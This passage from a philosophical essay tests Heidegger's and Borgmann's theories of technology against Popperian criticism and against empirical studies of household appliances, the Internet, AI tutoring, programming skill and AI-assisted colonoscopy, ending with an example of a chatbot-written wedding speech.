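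Heidegger's defenders can answer that we should expect this, because a condition for things to show up is not itself one of the things that show up, so observation cannot contradict it. Kant held that people experience everything in time. Nobody will ever observe an event that happens at no time, but his claim isn't empty, because he gave arguments for it and other philosophers have attacked them. In *Commentary on Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology"*, O'Brien similarly defends Heidegger by saying that critics such as Gilbert Ryle beg the question when they fault Heidegger for not accepting the basic assumptions of analytic philosophy, which he had rejected as untenable.

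O'Brien has a point, and Popper's criterion does not conflict with it, because Popper never said that only testable statements make sense. But Heidegger's position is more open to challenge than Kant's. Kant treats time as a condition of all human experience, whereas Heidegger thinks enframing began at some point and may end. So an age in which enframing prevails must differ from one in which it does not, and Heidegger must have some way of recognising the difference. He thinks he does, and offers the old bridge and the windmill as examples. If those examples fail, we have only his word that things ever showed up differently.

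Heidegger's modern examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. He cannot treat the tour groups as a sign that enframing has reached the Rhine if he would have drawn the same conclusion from an empty riverbank.

### Roman gold and medieval mills

In the first century, the Roman writer Pliny the Elder, who had served as an official in Spain, described how miners extracted gold there. They tunnelled into a mountain until it collapsed, then washed the gold out of the debris with water released from reservoirs. By his account, channels cut through the hills carried the water from as far as a hundred miles away. Pliny pictured the miners gazing like victors on the ruin of nature. At Las Médulas, in north-west Spain, they left red cliffs that tourists now visit.

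This looks very much like what Heidegger calls challenging. The miners forced gold out of the mountain, stored water until they needed it, and sent the gold to a mint whose coins paid an army. Medieval millers did something similar, to a lesser degree. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded roughly six thousand mills in England. At Toulouse, mill owners dammed the Garonne and, by the late fourteenth century, had formed a company with tradable shares. Shareholders who may never have ground any corn earned income from the river. The site became a hydroelectric plant in the nineteenth century.

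Heidegger could reply that extraction was only one way in which the earth showed up for the Romans, whereas today it has driven out the others. Pliny partly supports him, since he also calls the earth a sacred mother and suggests that earthquakes may be her indignation at the digging. But people object to mines today as well, some of them on religious grounds. If Pliny's protest is evidence that the earth could still be sacred to the Romans, modern protests should be evidence that it can still be sacred to us. Heidegger could also call the Spanish mines an early sign of enframing, on his principle that what comes first in essence shows itself last. Popper called this sort of move a "conventionalist twist". His example was the Marxists who, after their theory's predictions had failed, reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence so that they agreed, which saved the theory but made it impossible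 to refute.

Thomson's two epochs don't remove the difficulty. He traces the drive to master a world of objects back to Descartes, but Pliny's miners seem to have felt it about sixteen centuries earlier.

Feenberg better explains why the sharp break is so hard to find. He argues that people in every society "de-world" things when they turn them into technology. Someone who makes a wheel from a tree trunk keeps its roundness and discards the rest, including the shade and habitat it provided. Craftsmen did this too, but they also fitted the product into a way of life, so that the shape of a chalice belonged to its religious meaning as much as to its function. Feenberg thinks modern industry, as it developed under capitalism, neglected this second step. On his account, the difference between old and modern technology is one of emphasis and range, and historians can study how it arose.

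The evidence favours Feenberg. Modern people extract far more than the Romans did, over a much wider area. This is enough to support a serious criticism of modern technology, but not Heidegger's claim that modern technology is a completely different way of revealing.

Borgmann's date for the device paradigm also has a Roman counterexample. Wealthy Romans heated their baths and some of their houses with a hypocaust, a furnace that sent hot air under the floor. The bathers enjoyed the commodity, warmth, while the machinery was hidden in another room, which is close to Borgmann's definition of a device. He can answer that slaves stoked the furnace, so the owner still depended on other people, and that the public baths were among the most sociable places in a Roman city. Both are good answers, but they make the device paradigm a matter of degree before the Industrial Revolution as well as after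 it. Borgmann can accept that more easily than Heidegger can, because he did not think Being had sent the device paradigm, as Heidegger thought it had sent Enframing.

### The same in essence

When Heidegger calls agriculture a mechanised food industry in the 1953 lecture, he is repeating part of a sentence from his 1949 Bremen lectures. The original sentence added that this industry was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers, the blockade of countries and the making of hydrogen bombs. His defenders point out that "the same" does not mean "identical" in his vocabulary, and that different things can belong together. But that does not really answer the objection. To understand the gas chambers, we need to know why Germans murdered the Jews of Europe, and the answer has nothing to do with what the murders had in common with mechanised farming. The remark is worse because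 it came from a former Nazi party member who said very little else about the subject.

Critics who call the theory totalizing generalize from cases like this one. Feenberg, who complained that Heidegger could not tell electricity from atom bombs, says the same of "agricultural techniques and the Holocaust". This is a moral objection, but it is also a version of Popper's. If a theory describes a vaccine and a bomb in the same terms, it can't be used to predict which one a society will build, and neither outcome would count against it. Feenberg says in a note that he would change his mind if someone showed him how Heidegger expected actual devices to change, but that Heidegger's defenders have so far been evasive.

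Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek object on similar grounds. Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, complains that Heidegger gives one account of all technology, while people relate to devices in several ways. A person looks through glasses and hardly notices them, but has to read a thermometer, and may forget a heating system until it breaks down. Different cultures can also use the same device differently. Feenberg gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which adults use for work today. The Aztecs, who did not use wheels for transport, made small ones as children's toys. Ihde also suspects Heidegger of romanticism. Heidegger writes about a Greek temple with reverence and about a power station with distaste, but a sympathetic writer could describe the power station just as reverently.

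The point about reverence damages the historical claim because it concerns the examples on which that claim depends. If the contrast between the wooden bridge and the power station comes partly from the way Heidegger writes about them, it isn't evidence of two ways of revealing. The point about glasses and thermometers is less damaging, because Heidegger can agree that people relate to devices in several ways and still ask whether all of those ways now lie within a world of resources.

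Verbeek objects that Heidegger explains actual technologies by what makes them possible, a certain way of revealing, and so never has to learn anything from the technologies themselves. Verbeek wants philosophers to start from particular things instead and ask how each one changes what its users do and notice. If a philosopher could have written Heidegger's pages about the Rhine without knowing anything about turbines, readers are unlikely to learn much about turbines from them.

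The best reply to all three critics is that people judge an interpretation by how much of the material it makes sense of. Historians cannot rerun the French Revolution, and readers cannot falsify an interpretation of *Hamlet*, yet some interpretations of each are plainly better than others. Thomson defends Heidegger this way when he compares understanding enframing to seeing a drawing differently. Enframing connects things that otherwise look unrelated, such as the phrase "human resources", the tour group on the Rhine and the person who tracks their own sleep to get more done.

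But Popper's friends also felt that the theories they admired had opened their eyes. They saw confirmation everywhere, and a Marxist could find it on every page of the newspaper. So that feeling is a poor guide unless the interpretation also explains something better than a rival does, and could have explained it worse. Enframing explains better than instrumental theory why someone would want to optimize their own sleep, but it explains the gas chambers less well than ordinary political history does. A reader could use it for the first and not the second, but Heidegger did not present it as applying only to some cases.

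In *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg describes a choice facing theorists of modern society, of whom he thinks Borgmann is a well-known example. Detailed studies of particular technologies keep turning up cases that do not fit their theories. A theorist can make the theory so abstract that such cases no longer count against it, which removes most of its usefulness, or give up theory and describe one case after another. Feenberg looks for a way between the two. In *Critical Constructivism*, he says he "de-ontologizes" Heidegger and the Frankfurt School, the group of social critics to which Marcuse belonged. He keeps what he thinks they saw about modern societies and drops the idea that a history of Being lies behind it. In effect, this turns claims about how anything shows up into claims about history and institutions, which can be wrong.

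### What Borgmann's critics found online

Borgmann ran a greater risk of being shown wrong than Heidegger did. In 1992 he wrote about hyperintelligence, his term for e-mail and similar computer communication. He thought that people who met in this way could turn one another on and off like water from a tap. Feenberg quotes his description of them when they leave the network: "Their conversation is without depth and wit; their attention is roving and vacuous". This harsh description is a claim about how people behave, so others can test it by observation.

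Feenberg examined how people came to use Teletel and the Internet. The engineers who planned these networks had imagined that they would carry only valuable information, and were annoyed by the chatter that soon filled them. Feenberg borrows the term "interpretive flexibility" from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker for cases like this, in which users apply a technology to a problem its designers did not have in mind. Borgmann could write about conversation by computer only because users had already changed what computers were for. Feenberg thinks this history counts against Borgmann, since someone who looked for the essence of a network in its original design would have missed its main use.

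The ALS patients whom Feenberg studied in 1995 on Prodigy, a commercial online service, provide a more direct test. Borgmann's description implies that strangers who know each other only through a computer will not talk in depth about anything that matters. A few dozen of these patients and their carers had such conversations. Feenberg also saw political possibilities in such groups. AIDS patients had won concessions from doctors that other incurable patients had not, and he thought this was because the gay rights movement had already organised them. He thought computer networks might organise people with other diseases in the same way.

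The group refutes the claim that online conversation is always shallow, but not the claim that it usually is, which is probably what Borgmann meant. Feenberg chose the group because it was interesting, and its members had an unusually strong reason to be serious. He concedes that much of what people did on the networks enriched nobody, but adds that a full record of the conversations in the corridors of Borgmann's university would be no more uplifting. This is his strongest point, because Borgmann compared the best conversations in person with the worst ones online, and a fair test would compare typical ones.

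Some evidence also counts against Feenberg's own hopes. In *Critical Constructivism*, he writes that the Internet "once enhanced public debate" but has since come under the control of a few large corporations. Users in the 1980s and 1990s changed what the networks were for, but they could not make the change last on their own terms. This gives Borgmann's view some support, though Feenberg blames corporate power rather than a pattern in people's relation to devices.

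Other critics offer counterexamples from everyday life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Diane Michelfelder defended the telephone as a way of keeping a community together, and that several writers, including Verbeek, have argued that watching some films or television can be a focal activity. Verbeek also suggests that a CD player brings serious listening to more people and that a microwave oven invites more complex cooking. The CD player is a good example, but the microwave is a much weaker one.

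### How many exceptions?

Borgmann responded to such cases by arguing that a claim about a social pattern can hold despite some exceptions. This is reasonable, since scientists also accept some exceptions to their claims. But he needs to say how many exceptions he would allow, because a claim that holds despite any number of them, like Adler's explanations, can't be shown to be wrong.

His claims are about what usually happens, so they hold only if exceptions are a minority. He said that 90 per cent of households watched television after dinner. If the true figure had been 60 per cent, he could still have called it a pattern, though a weaker one. At 30 per cent, he would have been describing a habit of some households.

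A high figure would not be enough by itself, though, because Borgmann also claims that devices displace other activities. Suppose researchers follow a hundred families who buy a new device and a hundred similar families who do not. If 70 of the buyers spend fewer evenings together a year later, compared with only 30 of the others, his theory has passed a real test, even though 30 of the buyers did not change as he predicted. If the number is 70 in both groups, evenings together are disappearing for some other reason, and the theory has failed for that device, even though most of the buyers did change as he predicted.

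It also matters whether the exceptions have something in common. A few families who use their television to run a film club are scattered cases and do little to weaken Borgmann's theory. It would be more serious if devices for conversation, from the telephone onwards, regularly brought people closer together. Even if these are a small proportion of all devices, Borgmann would have to limit his theory to goods people can enjoy alone, such as warmth, food and entertainment. That theory would be narrower than the one he published, but still important.

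Borgmann makes such tests harder in two ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that focal things cannot be tested or quantified. He also came to place things and devices on a continuum, so he could call any apparent counterexample an intermediate case. The continuum is sensible, since a guitar with factory-made strings clearly belongs somewhere in the middle. But to keep it from protecting the theory against every counterexample, he would have to follow Popper's advice and say where a device belongs before anyone finds out what people do with it.

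Borgmann says that whether a device supports engagement depends partly on what its spread has displaced. Researchers can count displaced activities, such as shared meals and visits to friends, without measuring how much they meant. But no count could show that an evening of cooking is worth more than the evening of television that replaced it. Borgmann has to persuade people of that by describing the two evenings well, and they may disagree with him without being wrong about the facts.

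## What does the evidence say about devices displacing skill and shared life?

Borgmann's theory implies three things that researchers can check: devices should free people from effort, households that adopt them should give up shared activities, and people who rely on a device should lose the skill it replaces, so that they cannot do the task without it. The strongest version of this last prediction, that people never regain the skill, would undermine Borgmann's reforms, which depend on people taking up cooking and music again. Heidegger said much less about daily life, so the studies bear mainly on Borgmann.

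### Housework before and after the machines

The historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan asked whether household machines had saved anyone work in *More Work for Mother* (1983), published a year before Borgmann's book, and summarized the evidence in an Invention & Technology article, *Less Work For Mother?*. Between 1920 and 1960, gas and electric ranges replaced wood and coal stoves in American homes, electric washers replaced washboards, and taps replaced buckets. Time studies from the first three decades of the century had found housewives doing fifty to sixty hours of unpaid work a week, and much larger surveys half a century later found the same. Wives with full-time jobs did about 35 hours on top of the job. The early samples were small, and researchers disagreed about whether an hour at the playground counted as work, but their results hardly varied.

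Time spent on laundry even rose slightly, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Cowan stresses that the machines removed drudgery, and that nobody who had washed a sheet by hand would want to go back. But families used the machines to raise their standards. Men stopped wearing detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing, and teenagers began changing their underwear every day. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

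The vacuum cleaner arrived as household servants were becoming scarcer, falling from 98.9 per thousand Americans in 1900 to 58 in 1920. In comfortable homes, the wife therefore took over the maid's cleaning, using a machine instead of a broom. Daminger's *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* quotes Cowan's remark that the housewife of 1950 could produce alone what had taken her 1850 counterpart a staff of at least three.

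Cowan also looked at who had done the work of the hearth, which the whole family shared in Borgmann's household. With gas and electricity, nobody had to chop or carry wood any more, but somebody still had to cook, so the machines mostly saved work for everyone except the mother. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the book in 1983, also pointed to the loss of servants and the jobs many wives now held, and described the result as more work for mother. In Cowan's account, the men's share had already begun to shrink with the cast-iron stove, Borgmann's example of a thing, which had itself once been something of a device because it burned less wood than an open hearth and left the men less to cut.

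Her findings support Borgmann's claim that central heating ended work a family had shared, but not the idea that devices gave people free time, at least for full-time housewives. The average wife's hours probably did fall, since employed wives did less housework and the share of married women in paid work rose from 24.8 per cent in 1950 to 50.1 per cent in 1980. Borgmann could reply that ten times as much clean laundry is the growth in consumption he described. But he also thought people filled the hours devices saved with easy entertainment, and devices saved these women little time.

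Hours are also a crude measure of the skill and engagement Borgmann cared about. The Kirkus reviewer asked whether driving a child to a ballet class was the same sort of labour as beating rugs. Cowan interrupted her article five times to drive somewhere, once to collect her husband, who was stranded at the station. A time diary records the effort of such trips as housework but doesn't show whether they were a burden or part of a shared life.

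The history of laundry and shopping raises a problem for Borgmann's pattern, because some work moved back to the housewife. In the 1920s, almost every American city neighbourhood had a commercial steam laundry. A family sent out dirty shirts and got back clean ones, without seeing the machinery or doing the work. That is very close to Borgmann's definition of a device, but the home washing machine replaced it and gave the housewife more to do. Cowan attributes this to the housewife's labour being unpaid, which made buying a machine once seem more sensible than paying for a service every week. The iceman, the milkman and the grocer also stopped delivering once wives could drive. One time-use expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

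On this evidence, the extra work came from how households and shops organised the use of the new machines. An electric motor does not require each family to own one. Aurora's *Is Women's Liberation A Myth?*, which introduces an interview with Cowan, says she also disputes the usual view that industrialisation turned the home from a centre of production into one of consumption. Borgmann's account of the furnace assumes something like that view, and the washing machine is a strong counterexample to it.

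Families lost some skills for good reasons. Cowan quotes an 1885 letter in which a mother tells her daughter how to nurse someone with cholera, using mustard plasters on the stomach and cloths wrung out in hot water for the cramps. Few parents today could do this, and they do not need to, because of vaccines, antibiotics and clean water. Evidence that people lost a skill is therefore not enough to show that they were harmed. That also depends on whether they still need the skill and whether exercising it was worth something to them.

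### Meals, networks and colleagues

Borgmann's best-known example of a shared practice is dinner. In a 2013 paper, Lindsey Smith, Shu Wen Ng and Barry Popkin compared American food surveys and time diaries from 1965 to 2008. The share of women who cooked on a given day fell from 92 to 68 per cent, while the share of men rose from 29 to 42 per cent. Most of the decline in cooking came before 1992. The timing fits Borgmann's prediction, since frozen meals and microwave ovens spread in those years, but more wives also took paid work then. Cowan thinks household technology made it easier for women to take jobs but was not the reason they did, so devices may have contributed to the decline without causing it.

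Data on eating together are more recent than data on cooking. The 2025 *World Happiness Report* used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report everything they did the previous day. In 2023, about one in four Americans had eaten every meal alone the day before, 53 per cent more than in 2003. This is a loss of the kind of engagement Borgmann valued. The microwave can't explain the increase, because most households already had one in 2003. Smartphones are a more likely cause, but so are smaller households, and surveys of this kind can't separate the two because they don't follow the same people before and after they get a device.

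In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave computers and Internet access to families in Pittsburgh and followed them through their first year or two online. Their 1998 report covered 169 people in 73 households. People who used the Internet more went on to talk less with the family members they lived with. Their circles of friends shrank a little, and they became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people were using the Internet mostly to communicate. The findings looked like good evidence for Borgmann, who had written harshly about conversation by computer a few years earlier.

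In 2002 the same team reported that most of the bad effects had disappeared when they followed up with 208 people from the original project after three years. They also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In that group, Internet use was generally associated with more social contact and greater well-being. Outgoing people and those with plenty of support did better, while introverts and those with little support did worse.

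The reversal may have happened because more of people's friends were online by 2002, or because beginners had got used to a novelty. Whatever the reason, the kind of technology alone does not explain the harm, because the Internet remained a network for exchanging messages. These studies measured engagement with other people, the subject of Borgmann's prediction, but they had no randomly chosen comparison group without the Internet. The result for introverts is less comforting, since a device that helps people who already have a rich social life and harms those without one can look harmless on average while the people who most need a shared practice lose it.

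AI assistants may affect shared life at work in a similar way. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an early interview study of junior software developers, reports that before AI, juniors settled technical doubts by reading documentation, searching forums or asking a more experienced colleague. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked colleagues about syntax, which library to choose or how to implement something. They still asked senior staff about project conventions, business rules and the software's overall design.

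Borgmann thought that people come to know much of their world through others with different skills, and a junior's small questions are one way this happens. But a junior who can get routine answers from a machine might use a colleague's time for better questions, and busy seniors may be relieved to get fewer small ones. In the interviews, juniors described a change in engagement, but this cannot show whether they now know their colleagues less well, because the researchers had no comparable group that worked without AI.

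### Learning with the answer at hand

Most participants in those interviews also said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Two experiments tested this with random assignment or controlled groups, so they are much better evidence on skill than people's impressions.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey over about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades. Some students practised with GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions meant to protect learning. It drew on material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, guided students with hints instead of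 giving answers. A control group had only the usual resources, such as textbooks.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base improved students' performance during practice by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm. Bastani and her colleagues think students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising.

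Students who used GPT Tutor did far better in practice, but they did not do correspondingly better when they worked on their own. The abstract claims only that the safeguards prevented most of the damage. So a teacher can infer very little about what students have learned from their good performance with an AI.

The two tutors used the same model, which is strong evidence that the harm came from the design. That favours Feenberg, who wants people to choose between designs, over anyone who thinks this kind of technology harms learning whatever form it takes. It also supports Borgmann, because GPT Tutor worked by withholding the commodity, the finished answer that GPT Base provided, and so left the reasoning to students. The experiment shows that designers can build a tool like GPT Tutor, but not whether students will choose it when one like GPT Base is just as easy to open.

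A programming experiment gives some idea of what adults do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants, recruited programmers with at least a year's experience of Python. They asked them to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even though the researchers had explicitly warned those in the second pilot. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another platform and record participants' screens.

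In the main experiment, 52 people had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it. The average score was 50 per cent for the group with AI and 67 per cent for the group without (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors, probably because those who worked without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

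Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
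| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Everyone used the same assistant, so the differences between them cannot come from its design. They may come from how people engaged with it, which fits Borgmann's later view that whether something is a thing or a device depends partly on the user. But people weren't assigned to these patterns, and the groups are very small. The programmers who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, which gave them an incentive to hand the work to the assistant, as employers often do.

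Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the quiz measured skill that people had failed to gain rather than lost. Because they took it straight after the task, it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up with a week of practice. People using AI spent less time actively coding and found the task easier, but both groups said they had enjoyed it. If people enjoy their work but understand it less, they and their employers may not notice anything wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with newer tools that write code without being prompted at each step. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

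Other results are more favourable to AI. In a 2024 experiment with 274 learners in four areas of mathematics, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports gains of 17 per cent with hints written by ChatGPT, against 1.85 per cent with no help. The hints did about as well as a human tutor's. In one of the human studies in *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned about half a standard deviation more in an environment built for learning than with a plain assistant, but the study was small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth of a standard deviation to a full one. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, finds that AI can support learning when its designers forbid it to supply answers.

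These cases support the same conclusion as GPT Tutor. A meta-analysis of generative AI in universities, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found that the effects did not differ significantly by platform, model version or type of task. The platform result is weak evidence against these cases, because the same commercial platform can provide either hints or answers, so comparing platforms is a poor test of which teaches better. The result on model versions gives no sign that a more capable model teaches better.

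*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled studies, AI often raises immediate performance but leaves unassisted ability unchanged or lower, with results depending heavily on the design. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society. Experiments can measure what people learn but are small and short, while companies with millions of users can see how people use AI but not what they could do without it. The broad version of Borgmann's prediction therefore remains open.

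### Endoscopists without their AI

Students and novices never had the skill, so researchers need to study experts to find out whether people lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

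*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it only on certain dates. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 that the same doctors carried out afterwards on days without AI. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the fall, long experience did not protect them from it.

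The study's design leaves room for doubt about whether AI was the cause. The doctors were not randomly assigned to have AI, and the first period was autumn while the second was mostly winter. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against blaming AI alone. The centres may also have been busier, since the researchers counted 1,382 eligible colonoscopies after the introduction, with and without AI, against 795 before. The rate at which doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

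*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most important test of the idea of an irrecoverable loss, because the researchers took the AI away completely. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

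Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference between the first and last rates. The experienced doctors' rates barely changed throughout. So AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but it did not reduce their skill or produce the lasting improvement the researchers had hoped for.

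Pedersen and his colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI. Doctors who get used to a box appearing around each polyp may search the screen less actively, and an earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used AI.

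A Japanese study weakens that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched examinations over three years at a single centre where half of the rooms had AI. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use throughout, as in Poland. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI while the weaker ones stayed at the same level. Pedersen and his colleagues object that doctors naturally improve over three years, so their growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

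AI may affect doctors differently if they learn with it from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own. This is very weak evidence because the study included only six doctors, and it conflicts with the Norwegian finding that beginners kept no benefit.

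*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills. Together, the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies provide only weak evidence of a lasting loss. A loss while AI is in regular use remains possible, and it would matter if the system failed. The studies measure skill, but not whether the doctors found the work less absorbing or talked less with colleagues, and none compares different designs of AI. A tool that showed its marks only after the doctor had finished looking might preserve the habit of searching, as GPT Tutor preserved the students' reasoning. A hospital could test this by comparing it with a tool that shows its marks during the search.

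## How does AI look through the two theories?

Experiments on AI and skill measure what people can do without AI. Heidegger and Borgmann also cared about what people do for one another and how things look to them, which an everyday example shows better than a test score. Suppose Anna has agreed to speak at her brother's wedding on Saturday. On Thursday night she types a few lines about the couple into a chatbot and asks for a warm, funny, five-minute speech. It arrives in seconds, and she changes two words and prints it.

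### The speech as a commodity

In Borgmann's terms, the chatbot is a device, at least as Anna uses it, and the speech is the commodity it provides. In *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, Hildebrand classifies ChatGPT the same way, listing its writing of a letter alongside a switch that gives light and a dial that gives heat.

The speech meets Borgmann's four conditions for availability. It is instantaneous, where writing one might have taken several evenings. It is ubiquitous, since Anna could have ordered it in the taxi to the church. It is easy, because she doesn't need to know what makes a joke work. It is also fairly safe, because the dangers of a wedding speech are social and companies train their chatbots to avoid giving offence, so the story about the groom's former girlfriend is unlikely to appear. But chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented details, which Thomson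 prefers to call confabulation, and the speech might mention a childhood holiday that never happened. Anna has to check for this, a burden Borgmann would expect engineers to try to remove next.

The machinery consists mainly of two rounds of training and a data centre. In the first round, the company collected an enormous amount of writing and adjusted billions of numbers in a computer model until it could predict the next piece of text. In the second, it paid people to compare the model's answers and adjusted the model towards the ones they preferred. The data centre performs the calculations whenever somebody types a request. Anna sees only a box to type in. If the company replaced the model overnight, she would probably notice only that the jokes were better, as Borgmann's television viewers noticed only a better picture.

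Even the engineers who build a neural network can't fully see its machinery. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) contrasts such networks with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which physicists can read and dispute. No one writes down a trained network's assumptions, because they emerge from millions of small adjustments.

The device replaces the work of writing the speech. Anna might have rung her brother's old flatmate for stories, asked her mother which of them she could tell, and spent some evenings thinking about what her brother is like. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* (2026) makes the same argument about a bedtime story. When a parent tells the story, the child also gets time with the parent, whereas a chatbot can supply the story while the parent does the washing-up. The essay counts writing among Borgmann's focal practices because finding the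 right words takes attention and knowledge of the subject.

However, people have long hired ghostwriters or copied from books of model speeches, and Anna still has to stand up and deliver hers. A ghostwriter, though, would at least have asked about her brother. Writing may also be a bad burden for her, for instance if the wedding is in her second language. Hildebrand concedes that many mental chores are no loss and that hardly anyone regrets the calculator. One way to tell whether the speech is more like a sum or a family dinner is to ask whether her brother would mind learning how it was written, since hardly anyone minds learning that a sum came from a calculator.

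### The speech as standing reserve

Heidegger would ask how things show up for the people and firms involved. Suppose a father wrote a toast to his daughter for guests who knew her, and posted it online in 2009. To a company training a model, the toast is one sample among billions, useful for improving the model's predictions, and another toast would do as well. This is very close to what Heidegger means by standing reserve, in which one item can substitute for another.

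Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, sees the same thing in the arithmetic of language models. A model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers and scores how relevant the fragments are to one another. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so a fragment can gain weight only if others lose it. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Shakeri interprets this as forcing everything in language onto a single scale, though he says he doesn't mean it as a literal identity. He is right to be cautious. Any weighted average does the same, including a teacher's final mark, so softmax is much weaker evidence than the company's treatment of the toast.

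AI's use of electricity fits Heidegger's account most easily, since the data centre needs power stations to be ready whenever someone types. But Anna's kettle also needs them to be ready. AI adds to the demand on the grid without changing what the river is to the engineers.

Anna's words also become data. To get a personal speech, she may have mentioned that her father died when her brother was nine. Depending on the service and her settings, the company may keep this and use it to train later models. Hildebrand draws on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) to describe how firms build profiles of people's moods and personalities from what they do online. In Zuboff's account, firms then found they could predict behaviour better by steering it.

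The people who compare AI answers resemble Heidegger's forester. A rater may know a lot about weddings and enjoy choosing the better of two wedding speeches, but the company needs only the preference, as the lumber industry needed only the cellulose. The *Typology* makes a similar point about the workers behind next-day deliveries, whose labour customers are not supposed to see.

It is harder to tell how Anna sees the wedding. She may have come to see her brother as a set of details to enter, or she may love him and be tired. As with the forester, her actions fit either explanation. We can therefore be more confident that Heidegger's account describes the company's dealings with text and data, which other people could check, than that it describes her.

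### Settling for less

Thomson worries about people like Anna getting used to such speeches. He expects readers will soon be able to order stories in the style of their favourite novelists, with themselves as the hero. He guesses, charitably, that these might be 70 per cent as good as the novelists' own work, but they would arrive at once, and readers could ask for endless changes without offending an author. Thomson fears people will lower their expectations of both machines and themselves to that level. He recalls that Dreyfus used to tell his students that the real danger was people becoming more like computers.

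Thomson explains cheating with AI in the same way. If students see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, handing in a chatbot's essay is rational. He thinks the problem disappears once they learn that education is meant to develop their own capacities. That seems too hopeful, since a student who understands this could still cheat to meet a deadline.

Part of Thomson's argument depends on how well machines write. When he asked GPT-4 for a philosophy joke, it wrote one about a philosopher who refused to tip a waiter because he was a proponent of "no-ethics". Thomson concluded that comedy writers' jobs were safe for the foreseeable future, and he expects AI to remain far below the best human writers. This is a forecast about engineering, and Heidegger's account of enframing gives no reason to believe it. If a later model wrote as well as those writers, nobody would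 be settling for less in the sense Thomson describes.

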